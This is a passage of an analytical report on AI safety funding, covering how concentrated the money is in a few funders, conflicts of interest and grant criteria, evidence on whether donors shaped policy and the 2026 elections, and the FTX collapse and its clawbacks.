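| Four smaller funders | $19 million | $10 million, with no forecast for two of them | Varies |
| **Total** | **$554 million** | **$1.78 billion** | |

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the listed money in 2025, and the forecasts imply about 56% for 2026. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each funder's share and adding up the results. Dividing one by that sum gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration:

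2025: 1 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 1.8 funders

2026: 1 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 2.6 funders

The list has eleven names, but in 2025 the money was more concentrated than it would have been with two equal funders.

The table counts some dollars twice. Coefficient Giving gives money to BlueDot Impact, one of the smaller funders, which then makes its own grants. Another small fund makes some grants through Manifund, and Lightcone Commons distributes money from several people who also give in other ways. This double counting makes the field look slightly less concentrated than it is. Removing Lightcone Commons, Manifund and BlueDot from the table would raise Coefficient Giving's forecast share only from 56% to 57%.

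The money missing from the table is a bigger problem. The Coefficient Giving figure for 2025 counts only published grants, so its real share may have been higher. The table also leaves out governments, universities and the Future of Life Institute, and including them would lower its share. The 2026 column is less reliable than the 2025 column. Longview's forecast, for example, assumes it will direct as much money in the second half of the year as in the first.

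Decisions about grants are nearly as concentrated as the money. Coefficient Giving has about 70 of the roughly 110 people who work on AI safety grants at these funders, so a staff shortage there affects the whole field. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there when it was still called Open Philanthropy, wrote in a forum comment that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its giving for a year or two. He said his team had also found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

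The smaller funders are better at starting projects than at sustaining them. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025 and Coefficient Giving made 226, but Manifund's average grant was about $26,000, while Coefficient Giving's was $1.8 million. A researcher who has fallen out with Coefficient Giving could pay for a few months' work with an average-sized Manifund grant, but would need dozens of them to run a laboratory.

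Grantmakers also do more than choose among applications. According to *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, they may write a proposal for a new organisation and then look for someone to found it. They also suggest new work to existing groups and push them to be more ambitious. This can be very useful in a young field that lacks experienced managers, but it can also spread a funder's mistaken view of the problem to many groups that look independent of one another.

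### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In mid-2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several areas that Open Philanthropy had been supporting, including work on whether AI systems could have minds that matter morally and on the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates. Good Ventures said these areas made up less than 5% of its annual giving.

Moskovitz discussed the decision with critics on the EA Forum. He said bad publicity was only part of the reason. Controversial grants also used up his attention, energy and political influence, and he had less of those to spare than money. He wanted to support work he was willing to personally answer for.

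That is reasonable for a donor to want, and no group has a right to another person's money. But it shows that a donor's concern for reputation can affect which questions researchers study. It also complicates the evidence that Moskovitz and Tuna keep funding AI safety despite hostility, because they have dropped some smaller unpopular causes while keeping their largest.

One of the main critics was Oliver Habryka, whose organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, runs LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. Open Philanthropy had been one of Lightcone's largest funders. Habryka argued that the effects went well beyond the 5%, because groups had to guess which topics might lose them their funding, and one unpopular project could end support for all of a group's work. Critics also said that projects linked to the rationality community, and some policy work with the political right, had become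 harder to fund. If the critics were correct about the work with conservatives, a decision meant to protect the donors' reputation may have damaged it, since the fiercest attacks on the movement two years later came from the right, where it had few allies.

Good Ventures did not tell Open Philanthropy's staff to change their minds about these areas, and the staff could still recommend them to other donors. *Forethought has room for more funding* gives an example of how this can work. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, and Longview have both endorsed Forethought and are recommending it to donors they know. These endorsements help, but because its research is "pretty unusual", Forethought relies mostly on private donors who share its outlook, and they don't give enough to meet its needs easily.

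The withdrawals were also less complete than critics feared. Longview now runs a fund for work on digital minds. Habryka launched a grants programme, Lightcone Commons, in 2026, and Moskovitz was among its first donors despite their dispute. Smith, mentioning shrimp welfare, asked Berger whether he minded that others found some of this work weird. Berger replied that being weird "is a cost", but that backing ideas most voters would not support is a healthy role for philanthropy.

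Cameron Meyer Shorb runs Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research in one of the areas that Good Ventures left. He told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. He hopes that midsize donors will be important in future, and has already met a couple of Anthropic employees.

### Grants without a written scoring system

A former head of an AI policy group complained in 2025 that the largest AI safety funders had no formal way to score applications. He had helped county officials in the western United States choose which homelessness programmes to fund. Judges there scored programmes under published rules, awarding up to eight points for providing as many homes as promised and up to three for getting clients health insurance. Applicants could work out how well they had done and why a rival had won.

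He found nothing comparable at Open Philanthropy, Longview or the other three large funders he examined, and he could find nobody on their AI safety teams who had made grants at a traditional foundation. He said he had never known how many meetings with officials or changes to bills his funders expected. He argued that without written criteria, grantmakers can end up funding projects and people they happen to like. Most of them had been researchers, so they might prefer research to campaigning. His own group campaigned and depended on these funders, so he wasn't a neutral observer, but that doesn't make his complaint wrong.

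Scoring works best when officials can count the result, as they can with homes but not with catastrophes that did not happen. A funder that gave points for meetings and citations would soon pay for many of both. Written scores might also have ruled out the unusual projects that hits-based giving is supposed to find.

These are reasons not to let a points total decide every grant, but the critic would let grantmakers overrule the score if they explained why in writing. That seems a modest request, given that they can commit $160 million within six weeks of a first conversation. Some useful criteria also don't require predicting a grant's effects. A funder could ask whether an evaluator will publish findings about every AI company on the same terms, how much of its income comes from holders of AI shares, and whether it could survive without its largest donor.

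### Safeguards and the conflicts they leave

Recusal is the usual remedy for a personal conflict of interest. A grantmaker whose wife works for an applicant takes no part in the decision and leaves it to colleagues. This works well for a single grant but badly when the conflict concerns a whole field. Almost any grant for AI policy could help or hurt Anthropic, so someone with close ties to the company would have to stay out of the entire programme, and their views might still influence their colleagues.

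Small funds face another difficulty, because in a close-knit field the people who know most about an applicant are often the applicant's friends or former colleagues. In an early discussion, *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund expected to have a more formal policy by the next round of grants. A written policy is better than relying on people to behave well. But if a fund excluded everyone who knew the applicants, it might have nobody left who could judge the research.

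Outsiders can search published grant lists for patterns, such as whether a funder supports critics of OpenAI more readily than critics of Anthropic. The lists leave out rejected applications and proposals that people never submitted because they expected a refusal. A funder could publish anonymous totals of the requests it turned down in each area, which would reveal much more about its preferences with little risk to applicants.

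Recipients can also protect themselves. Before taking on a partner, Epoch AI asks whether it will keep full editorial independence over anything it publishes, though it allows some exceptions, such as sensitive work for governments. This protects a report that Epoch AI has already decided to write, but it doesn't guarantee that the donor will renew the grant after reading it.

The most common answer to worries about concentrated funding is to bring in new donors. Tuna told Stanford PACS that donors other than Moskovitz and herself contributed over $200 million in 2025, roughly a fifth of what Coefficient Giving directed that year. But these donors take advice from the same staff, so they are little help to a researcher the staff have rejected.

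The new money may also make the field more dependent on the AI industry. Funders other than Coefficient Giving are forecast to give about $626 million more in 2026 than in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for $250 million of the increase, or 40%, and Longview's clients for $290 million. Researchers will have more donors to choose from, but if many of Longview's clients own AI shares, most of the donors will lose money when AI companies do. A safety group could then have many independent funders who all have the same financial reason to dislike findings that hurt AI companies.

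Public funding would solve more of the problem. Congress could charge every large AI company a fee and use it to pay evaluators the companies do not choose. The fee could stay the same when share prices fell, and no evaluator would have to please a shareholder. But Congress would have to be persuaded, and the groups most likely to lobby for such a law depend on the donors whose influence it would reduce.

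## Whether the money has changed policy

Safety groups' chances of winning such a law depend partly on how much influence their funding gives them. So far the donors' money has clearly put people and proposals in front of officials, but it is much harder to find a decision that officials would have made differently without the money. The best candidate is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

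### Three kinds of money

Critics often add together money from different people under different rules. Charities cannot back candidates, but another type of nonprofit, the 501(c)(4), can lobby freely and do some election work. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates.

| Kind of money | Main examples | Can it support candidates? |
|---|---|---|
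| Charitable grants | Open Philanthropy's grants to the think tank RAND and the Horizon Institute | No |
| Company money | Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) | Anthropic's own terms forbid it |
| Personal political gifts | Dario Amodei's $1 million for the super PACs allied with Public First Action | Yes |

A complaint about one kind of money may not apply to the others. For instance, Amodei's gift is not evidence of how Moskovitz and Tuna use their foundation.

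### Fellows in Congress and federal agencies

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find one- or two-year posts in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks. Open Philanthropy was its first funder, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* Horizon says it aims to help policymakers keep up with new technology, which they struggled to do with social media.

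*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico investigation (Bordelon, 2023), reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows, some of them in key congressional offices. It also warned that the network might crowd out other worries about AI and benefit companies tied to it. Fortune (2023) described the influence as covert. That seems too strong, since Horizon publishes a list of its fellows, but few people reading a bill would think to check who paid the staff who worked on it.

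Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. He described them as the AI industry's staffers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Open Philanthropy is not an AI company, although its leaders had close ties to one. The description better fits a programme at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which has placed scientists in Congress for decades and in 2023 placed AI fellows there with money from Microsoft, Google and other technology firms.

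The placements are well documented, but their effect on legislation is not. A fellow can draft questions for a hearing or explain a technical clause, but the member of Congress decides how to vote. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, reports that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. Supporters can take this as a sign of success, and critics can take it as evidence of a lasting network. But people who apply for a policy fellowship usually already want a career in policy, so many might have found similar jobs without Horizon.

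### RAND and the 2023 executive order

RAND is a large research organisation that gets most of its money from the American government. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity, according to Politico, as quoted in Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023). RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had earlier founded a technology policy centre at Georgetown University with Open Philanthropy's money and worked in Biden's White House.

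Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Section 4 required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, security and test results. Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, mainly for that section. A hostile letter to RAND on the Senate Commerce Committee's website cites Politico's report and adds that the order included all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny himself told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week.

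RAND, an Open Philanthropy grantee, wrote drafts that shaped a presidential order, which is stronger evidence of influence than anything known about the Horizon fellows. But the donors can be credited with changing the order only if it would have been different without RAND, and RAND's advice would have been different without Open Philanthropy.

The order would probably have addressed similar topics without RAND. The White House had already persuaded leading AI companies in July 2023 to promise to test their models and share information about risks. Other experts were also recommending reporting rules, so the six matching recommendations are weaker evidence of RAND's influence than they appear. RAND's drafts more plausibly affected details, such as which developers had to report and what they had to disclose.

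The grants may not have changed RAND's advice much either. Matheny took charge in 2022, before the grants, and was already worried about dangerous technologies. Open Philanthropy may just have paid for more of the work he wanted RAND to do. That could still matter, because a think tank with more AI specialists can produce drafts quickly when the White House wants them.

Some RAND employees feared that the organization had become a vehicle for putting the movement's ideas into policy, according to a Politico newsletter, *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023). Spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday replied that RAND's job is to research important topics and share the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). The letter to RAND also mentions a spokesperson's statement that RAND gave only initial recommendations for some provisions.

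The argument continued after Biden left office. In the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, said he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". Buchanan had joined the White House under a law that lets universities and some nonprofits lend staff to the government, and he pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

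Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in 2024 but never finished it. Even if RAND's advice was decisive, the reporting requirement did not last.

### Britain's summit

In Britain, people from the AI safety field advised the government directly. In 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak set up a taskforce on advanced AI with £100 million of public money. Its chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had put money into Anthropic and had recently called for a slower race towards "God-like AI". Its advisory board included Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy. The taskforce also worked with several safety nonprofits, including the group that became METR.

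That November, Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where existential risk took up much of the agenda. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it committed them to little action. The taskforce had a more lasting result, because Sunak turned it into a permanent institute that tests advanced models. The Labour government elected in 2024 kept the institute and later renamed it the AI Security Institute.

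The donors' influence here is hard to measure because the taskforce ran on public money. Their earlier grants had helped build a field of researchers and organisations that ministers could turn to when they became interested. But ministers had other reasons to be interested in 2023. ChatGPT had made AI front-page news, and in May the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak the same month. He might well have held an AI summit without any safety advisers, though probably with a different agenda.

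### Two bills in California

A closer comparison is possible in California, because State Senator Scott Wiener took two AI safety bills to the same governor a year apart. The first, SB 1047, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe. The groups that formally sponsored the bill included Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research charity to which Open Philanthropy had given several million dollars.

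The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended more transparency. In September 2025 he signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns, but it omits SB 1047's rules on audits, shutdowns and catastrophic harm.

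Encode sponsored both bills, so its support cannot explain why only the second became law. The change in content is a better explanation. It is also a sign that the donors' power was limited, since Newsom rejected the rules that would have constrained AI companies most.

The groups may have influenced the agenda even though they got much less than they wanted. Without the fight over SB 1047, Newsom might not have asked for the academics' advice, and Wiener might not have had a second bill ready. But Wiener represented San Francisco, where many AI companies have their offices, and had his own reasons to take up the subject.

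### Paying for journalism

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement, trains reporters and helps pay for them to work in newsrooms. In October 2026 it was about to announce a larger programme, according to *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026). Tarbell pledged to spend $10 million on AI coverage by the end of 2027, and its director, Cillian Crosson, said newsrooms could apply for grants.

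Other donors also pay for journalism. The Gates Foundation, for example, has funded reporting on global development at *The Guardian*. Tarbell's fellows work under the editors of the newsrooms that host them, which limits what a donor can demand. But a newspaper without an AI reporter will probably publish more about AI if somebody else pays for one, and the fellows' training may affect which stories they think are important.

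The new grants are too recent to have had a measurable effect. To measure one later, a researcher could compare newsrooms that narrowly won a grant with those that narrowly missed one. If the donors' money slants coverage, the winners should publish more about extinction relative to bias or jobs, and perhaps fewer critical stories about safety groups.

Tarbell also publishes Transformer, whose election tracker is the source of some of the spending figures below. The tracker relies on official filings, so anyone who distrusts it because of its funding can check the figures against those filings.

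### What the election money bought

Bankman-Fried spent heavily on candidates in 2022, but super PACs devoted to AI became a major force only in the 2026 elections. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) cites a tracker showing that they spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future, the largest network on the industry's side, wants light regulation and one national set of rules. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Its main rival, the Public First network, wants stronger safeguards. Both networks have one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

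Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million by mid-October. The total includes gifts from researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research, and money from Guardrails Alliance, which is backed by technology workers and had raised $11.7 million. Curi mentions Coefficient Giving as a long-standing funder of safety groups but attributes none of the $48 million to it. One donor, Jacob Eliosoff, runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community. He said he started giving because he feared a rich industry group would frighten politicians into silence.

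Leading the Future's announced totals were much larger. It and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that it finished the elections with just over $20 million, and all the pro-industry super PACs together reported spending only $27.9 million on races. Unfulfilled pledges or affiliates' spending on other things may explain part of the gap. Brockman, for instance, withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted.

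The industry's side therefore had less direct spending than its opponents. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, puts the opponents' total at $44.4 million. Not all of that is effective altruist money, because it combines spending by safety donors with spending by those Gage calls AI populists, including teachers' unions and Democratic donors who care more about who controls AI than about extinction.

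Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said both gifts were for public education and policy work, and that the group could not use them to influence an election. This condition limits election spending less than it seems to. If Public First Action had planned to spend $20 million of its own on public education, Anthropic's gift would free that sum for other purposes, including elections. The group did have other money, having raised $80 million by June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

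The table shows races in which both sides took part.

| Race | Industry side | Safety or populist side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
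| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary | $612,000 against Buckhout in the general election | Don Davis (Democrat) won |
| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Guardrails Alliance opposed Flint | Sam Forstag (Democrat) won |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Guardrails Alliance backed Abdul El-Sayed (Democrat) | El-Sayed won |

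Democrats won all four general election races. The AI industry's side supported the winner in Florida, and its opponents supported the winners in the other three. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that day, so party explains these results better than AI money does. Gage makes a similar point about Guardrails Alliance and another populist group, Tomorrow Together. All 11 candidates they targeted lost, but most were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans.

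Public First's record also followed party lines. The Democrats it backed won, including Wiener, who is now going to Congress, while most of the Republicans it backed lost. Leading the Future's biggest general election bet, the Republican Darline Graham, lost the South Carolina Senate race despite $4.8 million in support from two allied super PACs.

The New York primary is more informative, because both leading candidates were Democrats. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent money to defeat him as a warning to others. Public First spent nearly twice as much to defend him, but he still lost. The winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not get an opponent of regulation. Fortune (2026) reported that Lasher told both AI companies in his victory speech, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

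Public First's co-leader, Brad Carson, called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it had shown how much money safety supporters could raise. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI argued that Leading the Future looked much less frightening after the race than before it. Both had an obvious interest in presenting the defeat this way, but their claim is plausible. If legislators keep quiet about AI because they fear one super PAC, a rival super PAC can make it safer for them to speak even if it loses every race.

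Win rates are a poor measure of whether the money has changed policy. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries and only one had lost, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Bores was the only candidate backed by Public First who had lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that cryptocurrency super PACs get such figures by giving small amounts to candidates who are almost certain to win. The main crypto network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

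Curi (2026) reports in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that Public First and Leading the Future spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but that their advertisements mostly avoided AI. A voter could have seen dozens of them without learning that rules for AI companies were at stake, so the election results don't show whether voters supported either network's policies.

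### Why influence is hard to prove

Donors usually support people who already agree with them. Suppose a legislature has 100 members, and 40 of them want an AI safety law. A donor helps 30 of the 40 at the next election. Everyone keeps their seat and votes as they would have anyway. All 30 funded members vote for the law, but only 10 of the other 70 (about 14%) do. The money appears to have raised support by 86 percentage points, although it changed no votes. The same problem affects grants to think tanks that already favour a policy and fellowships for people who already worry about AI.

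Public opinion could also explain changes in policy. In a CNN poll in September 2026, after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, over 75% of respondents had fears or concerns about the growth of AI, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Much of the anger also concerned data centres and jobs, which have never been the safety donors' main worries. A legislator who took safety money in the spring and called for stricter rules in the autumn may have been responding to voters rather than donors.

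Critics can make their strongest case from what happened before any vote. Donors paid for specialists at RAND who drafted parts of a presidential order, for staff in Congress and for groups that sponsored state bills. People with this funding therefore helped choose which questions elected politicians decided. On this view, a bill's defeat doesn't show that the money had no influence, because thousands of other issues never reach a governor's desk at all. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) makes a broader complaint about election money, including Anthropic's, arguing that it affects who can afford to run and what they do once elected.

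The donors' defenders can point out that elected politicians or voters made the final decision in each case. Newsom vetoed the stricter bill, Trump revoked the order, and Bores lost despite $15 million in support. RAND and Buchanan say they gave advice through lawful channels, and officials were free to ignore it. The political scientist David Primo defended the election spending on Good Morning America, saying that AI money was going openly into persuading voters and that "this might actually be democracy functioning really well".

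The critics are right that donors influenced drafts and agendas, at least in RAND's case. The evidence that donors changed final decisions is much weaker. It is weakest for the elections, where party and public anger explain most of what happened. Primo's defence is also more convincing for advertisements, which voters can see, than for a draft that a think tank sends privately to the White House.

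### What a good test would compare

The fellowships would be the easiest programme to test. If more congressional offices wanted a Horizon fellow than Horizon could supply, Horizon could choose among suitable offices by lottery. Researchers could then compare the bills, amendments and hearing questions of the offices that won with those of the offices that lost. The lottery would mostly even out differences in how much the offices already cared about AI. The comparison could also show whether the fellows drew attention away from bias and surveillance or added expertise on those subjects.

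The effect of election money is harder to test because super PACs will not choose candidates at random. Researchers could record what candidates said about AI before any money arrived, then compare how the positions of those who received it changed with those of similar candidates in similar districts who did not. A change in position after the money arrived would be better evidence of influence than agreement with the donor. Researchers would also need to study candidates who received no money but feared being attacked, since the threat of spending can influence a candidate even if no money is spent.

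Brockman's withdrawn gift is unlikely to provide a useful natural experiment. It cut Leading the Future's budget by $25 million for reasons that had nothing to do with particular candidates, but the network finished with $20 million unspent, so a lack of money probably did not keep it out of any race.

The best evidence on the executive order would be its drafts. Historians could compare the White House's text before and after RAND's contributions, and check whether other advisers had already proposed the same wording. The public can request Biden's presidential records from January 2030, although some confidential advice may stay closed for up to 12 years after he left office.

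## What the collapse of FTX did to the money and the movement's name

The bankruptcy of FTX and the criminal trial of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, opened the records of a large donor. He gave to many of the same causes as Moskovitz and Tuna and spent far more on politics, but much of the money he gave away belonged to his customers.

### The rise of a donor

Torres traces the connection to 2012, when Bankman-Fried, then a physics student at MIT, had lunch with William MacAskill. MacAskill suggested that he take a well-paid job and give much of the income away. Bankman-Fried followed this advice and joined the trading firm Jane Street. His later crimes do not by themselves show that the advice was bad.

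In 2017 Sam Bankman-Fried founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm. Several of its first employees were effective altruists, and donors in the movement, including Jaan Tallinn, lent it money. In 2019 he started FTX, an exchange where customers could buy, sell and store cryptocurrency. In January 2022 investors valued FTX at $32 billion. Bankman-Fried was 29 and said he would give away nearly all of his fortune.

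He launched the FTX Future Fund the next month. According to the EA Forum's *Future Fund*, the fund planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022 and perhaps as much as $1 billion. Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, led a team of five that included MacAskill.

The fund gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, from which to recommend grants, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. It also held an open competition that drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks, and funded 69 of them.

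By late June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI received $20 million of this, or 15%, less than the effective altruism movement itself ($34 million) or pandemics and recovery from catastrophes ($30 million). But $20 million in four months was a lot for AI safety at the time. The Long-Term Future Fund, an older source of small grants, paid out $12.16 million for all its causes in the 16 months to April 2023, as Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *April 2023: Long-Term Future Fund grant recommendations*.

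### Nine days in November

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token that FTX had created. Four days later the head of Binance, a rival exchange, said he would sell his holding of the token. FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money, and on 8 November FTX stopped paying them because it no longer had enough. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

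FTX had told customers that their deposits were safe, but its software let Alameda draw on them almost without limit, and about $8 billion was missing. Alameda had used customers' money to repay lenders, invest in other companies, buy property and fund donations.

Bankman-Fried told a conference on 30 November that he "didn't try to commit fraud on anyone", Michigan Public reported. Three of his closest colleagues, including Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, then pleaded guilty and testified against him. A jury convicted him on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

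### What the giving bought him

Bankman-Fried's promise to give his money away made him unusually attractive to journalists. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, later collected some of the praise, including a CNBC reporter's description of him as the "Michael Jordan of crypto" and a Bloomberg report that he drove a Corolla, slept on a beanbag and had a "Robin Hood-like philosophy". Ellison testified that the company had provided luxury cars, but Bankman-Fried chose a Corolla because he thought it would be better for his image. He lived in a Bahamas penthouse that had cost about $30 million.

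The movement also vouched for Bankman-Fried, which gave him access that few 30-year-olds have. In March 2022 the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill offered to put him in touch with Elon Musk, then the world's richest man, who was thinking about buying Twitter. Musk asked whether MacAskill would vouch for him, and MacAskill answered, "Very much so!" Nothing came of the offer.

Bankman-Fried's political donations brought him more access. He openly gave about $40 million in the 2022 elections, mostly to Democrats, which made him a major player in Washington, according to Fox News. Prosecutors put the full sum at over $100 million, including donations colleagues had made in their own names with company money. Two of those colleagues pleaded guilty to breaking campaign finance law. Bankman-Fried later said he had given about as much to Republicans as to Democrats but had hidden the Republican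 donations to avoid bad press.

Sam Bankman-Fried testified to the Senate committee that oversees commodity trading and lobbied for a bill that would have put much of the cryptocurrency market under the commodities regulator. Critics thought the bill would suit FTX. Congress never passed it.

Bankman-Fried's most expensive attempt to elect one candidate also failed. Carrick Flynn, a researcher who had worked on AI policy and pandemics, ran in the 2022 Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon. Protect Our Future, a super PAC that Bankman-Fried funded, spent more than $10 million on advertisements for him. Flynn said he had never met Bankman-Fried. Local Democrats resented the outside money. Flynn received about 13,000 votes, which works out to more than $750 of super PAC spending per vote, and finished a distant second to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator.

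The donations therefore bought attention and meetings much more reliably than results, as AI money did in the 2026 elections. But Bankman-Fried didn't need to win a vote in Congress to benefit, because his reputation for generosity helped persuade customers and investors to trust him with their money.

### "Mostly a front"

Four days after the bankruptcy, Bankman-Fried answered questions that the journalist Kelsey Piper had sent him on Twitter. Piper published the exchange in Vox the next day as *Sam Bankman-Fried tries to explain himself*. Piper asked whether the "ethics stuff" had been "mostly a front". According to Futurism, he replied, "Yeah," then added that it wasn't all of it, "but it's a lot". He described a "dumb game we woke Westerners play", in which people say the right things so that everyone likes them. He also swore about regulators, whose goodwill he had spent a year seeking.

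Mother Jones says the interview was instrumental in destroying the altruistic image Bankman-Fried had projected for years. But people who read the whole exchange disagreed about what he had admitted. Some thought he meant that he never cared about the causes and gave only to look good. Others thought that by "ethics" he meant only the rules he claimed to follow while doing good. Just before the question, Piper had reminded him of an earlier interview in which he said people should not do wrong for the sake of a greater good. He might have been admitting that he had never believed this, while still caring about pandemics and animals. He later said he had been talking about the image-building that all companies do.

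He also complained, according to Molly White's report on the trial, that he had not expected the conversation to become public. Piper answered that he knew she was a journalist and had replied to an email she sent from her work address about the coming article. Roberts (2022) wrote in *Fortune* that his admissions could only send him to prison sooner. People seldom invent things that hurt them so badly, which is a reason to think he was candid. But he was also exhausted, and he had good reason to prefer looking cynical or careless to looking like a thief.

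Other evidence favours the narrow reading. Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and thought that rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" did not fit into that view, because all that mattered was how much good an act produced. Ellison was hoping for a lighter sentence, but Bankman-Fried had said something similar in public. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen described an imaginary bet with a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49% chance of destroying it, and Bankman-Fried said he would take it repeatedly.

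Each bet raises the expected value by 2%, because 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten bets:

expected value = 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22 times the original

chance that anything is left = 0.51¹⁰ ≈ 0.12%

Someone who looks only at expected value will keep betting until the world is almost certainly gone. Open Philanthropy also accepted risks for a higher average payoff, but its failed grants lost its donors' own money, whereas Bankman-Fried bet other people's deposits without their consent.

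The narrow reading, that Bankman-Fried sincerely wanted to do the most good but thought rules were for show, is in some ways worse for the movement, because it means he took a version of the movement's own reasoning too far. A pure cynic could have attached himself to any admired cause. MacAskill and other leaders had written against doing harm for the greater good, and they condemned him at once. Their critics reply that such warnings have little force when the rest of the philosophy encourages people to multiply probabilities by enormous stakes.

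### Unpaid grants and clawbacks

The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, the day before the bankruptcy. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) warned in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Longterm Wiki's summary of their announcement puts the fund's total commitments at about $160 million. Some recipients had already left jobs or hired staff. Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for replacement money, but paused most new longtermist grants while it worked out how many more projects now depended on it.

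Recipients who had already been paid risked a clawback, in which a bankruptcy estate recovers money paid out before the bankruptcy. US federal law lets an estate reclaim what an insolvent company gave away in the two years before it filed, and state laws often allow longer. A seller who charged the company a fair price can usually keep the payment, but a charity gave nothing in exchange for its grant, so it may have to return the money even if it knew nothing about the fraud.

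The Future Fund had existed for only nine months when FTX collapsed, so every grant it made fell within the two-year lookback period for clawbacks. Suppose a small laboratory received $1 million from FTX in May 2022 and had spent $600,000 on salaries by November. The estate can claim the whole $1 million, although the laboratory has only $400,000 left. The two sides usually settle, because a lawsuit could cost the estate more than it would recover. Until they do, the laboratory cannot safely spend what remains.

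| Recipient | Money from FTX sources | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team became METR | $1.25 million | Said it would return the whole grant because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors |
| Center for AI Safety | $6.5 million | The estate went to court in October 2023 to obtain its records |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | About $5 million | The estate demanded the money back, and the two sides later settled |
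| Effective Ventures | $26.8 million in 2022 | Agreed in December 2023 to repay an amount equal to all of it |

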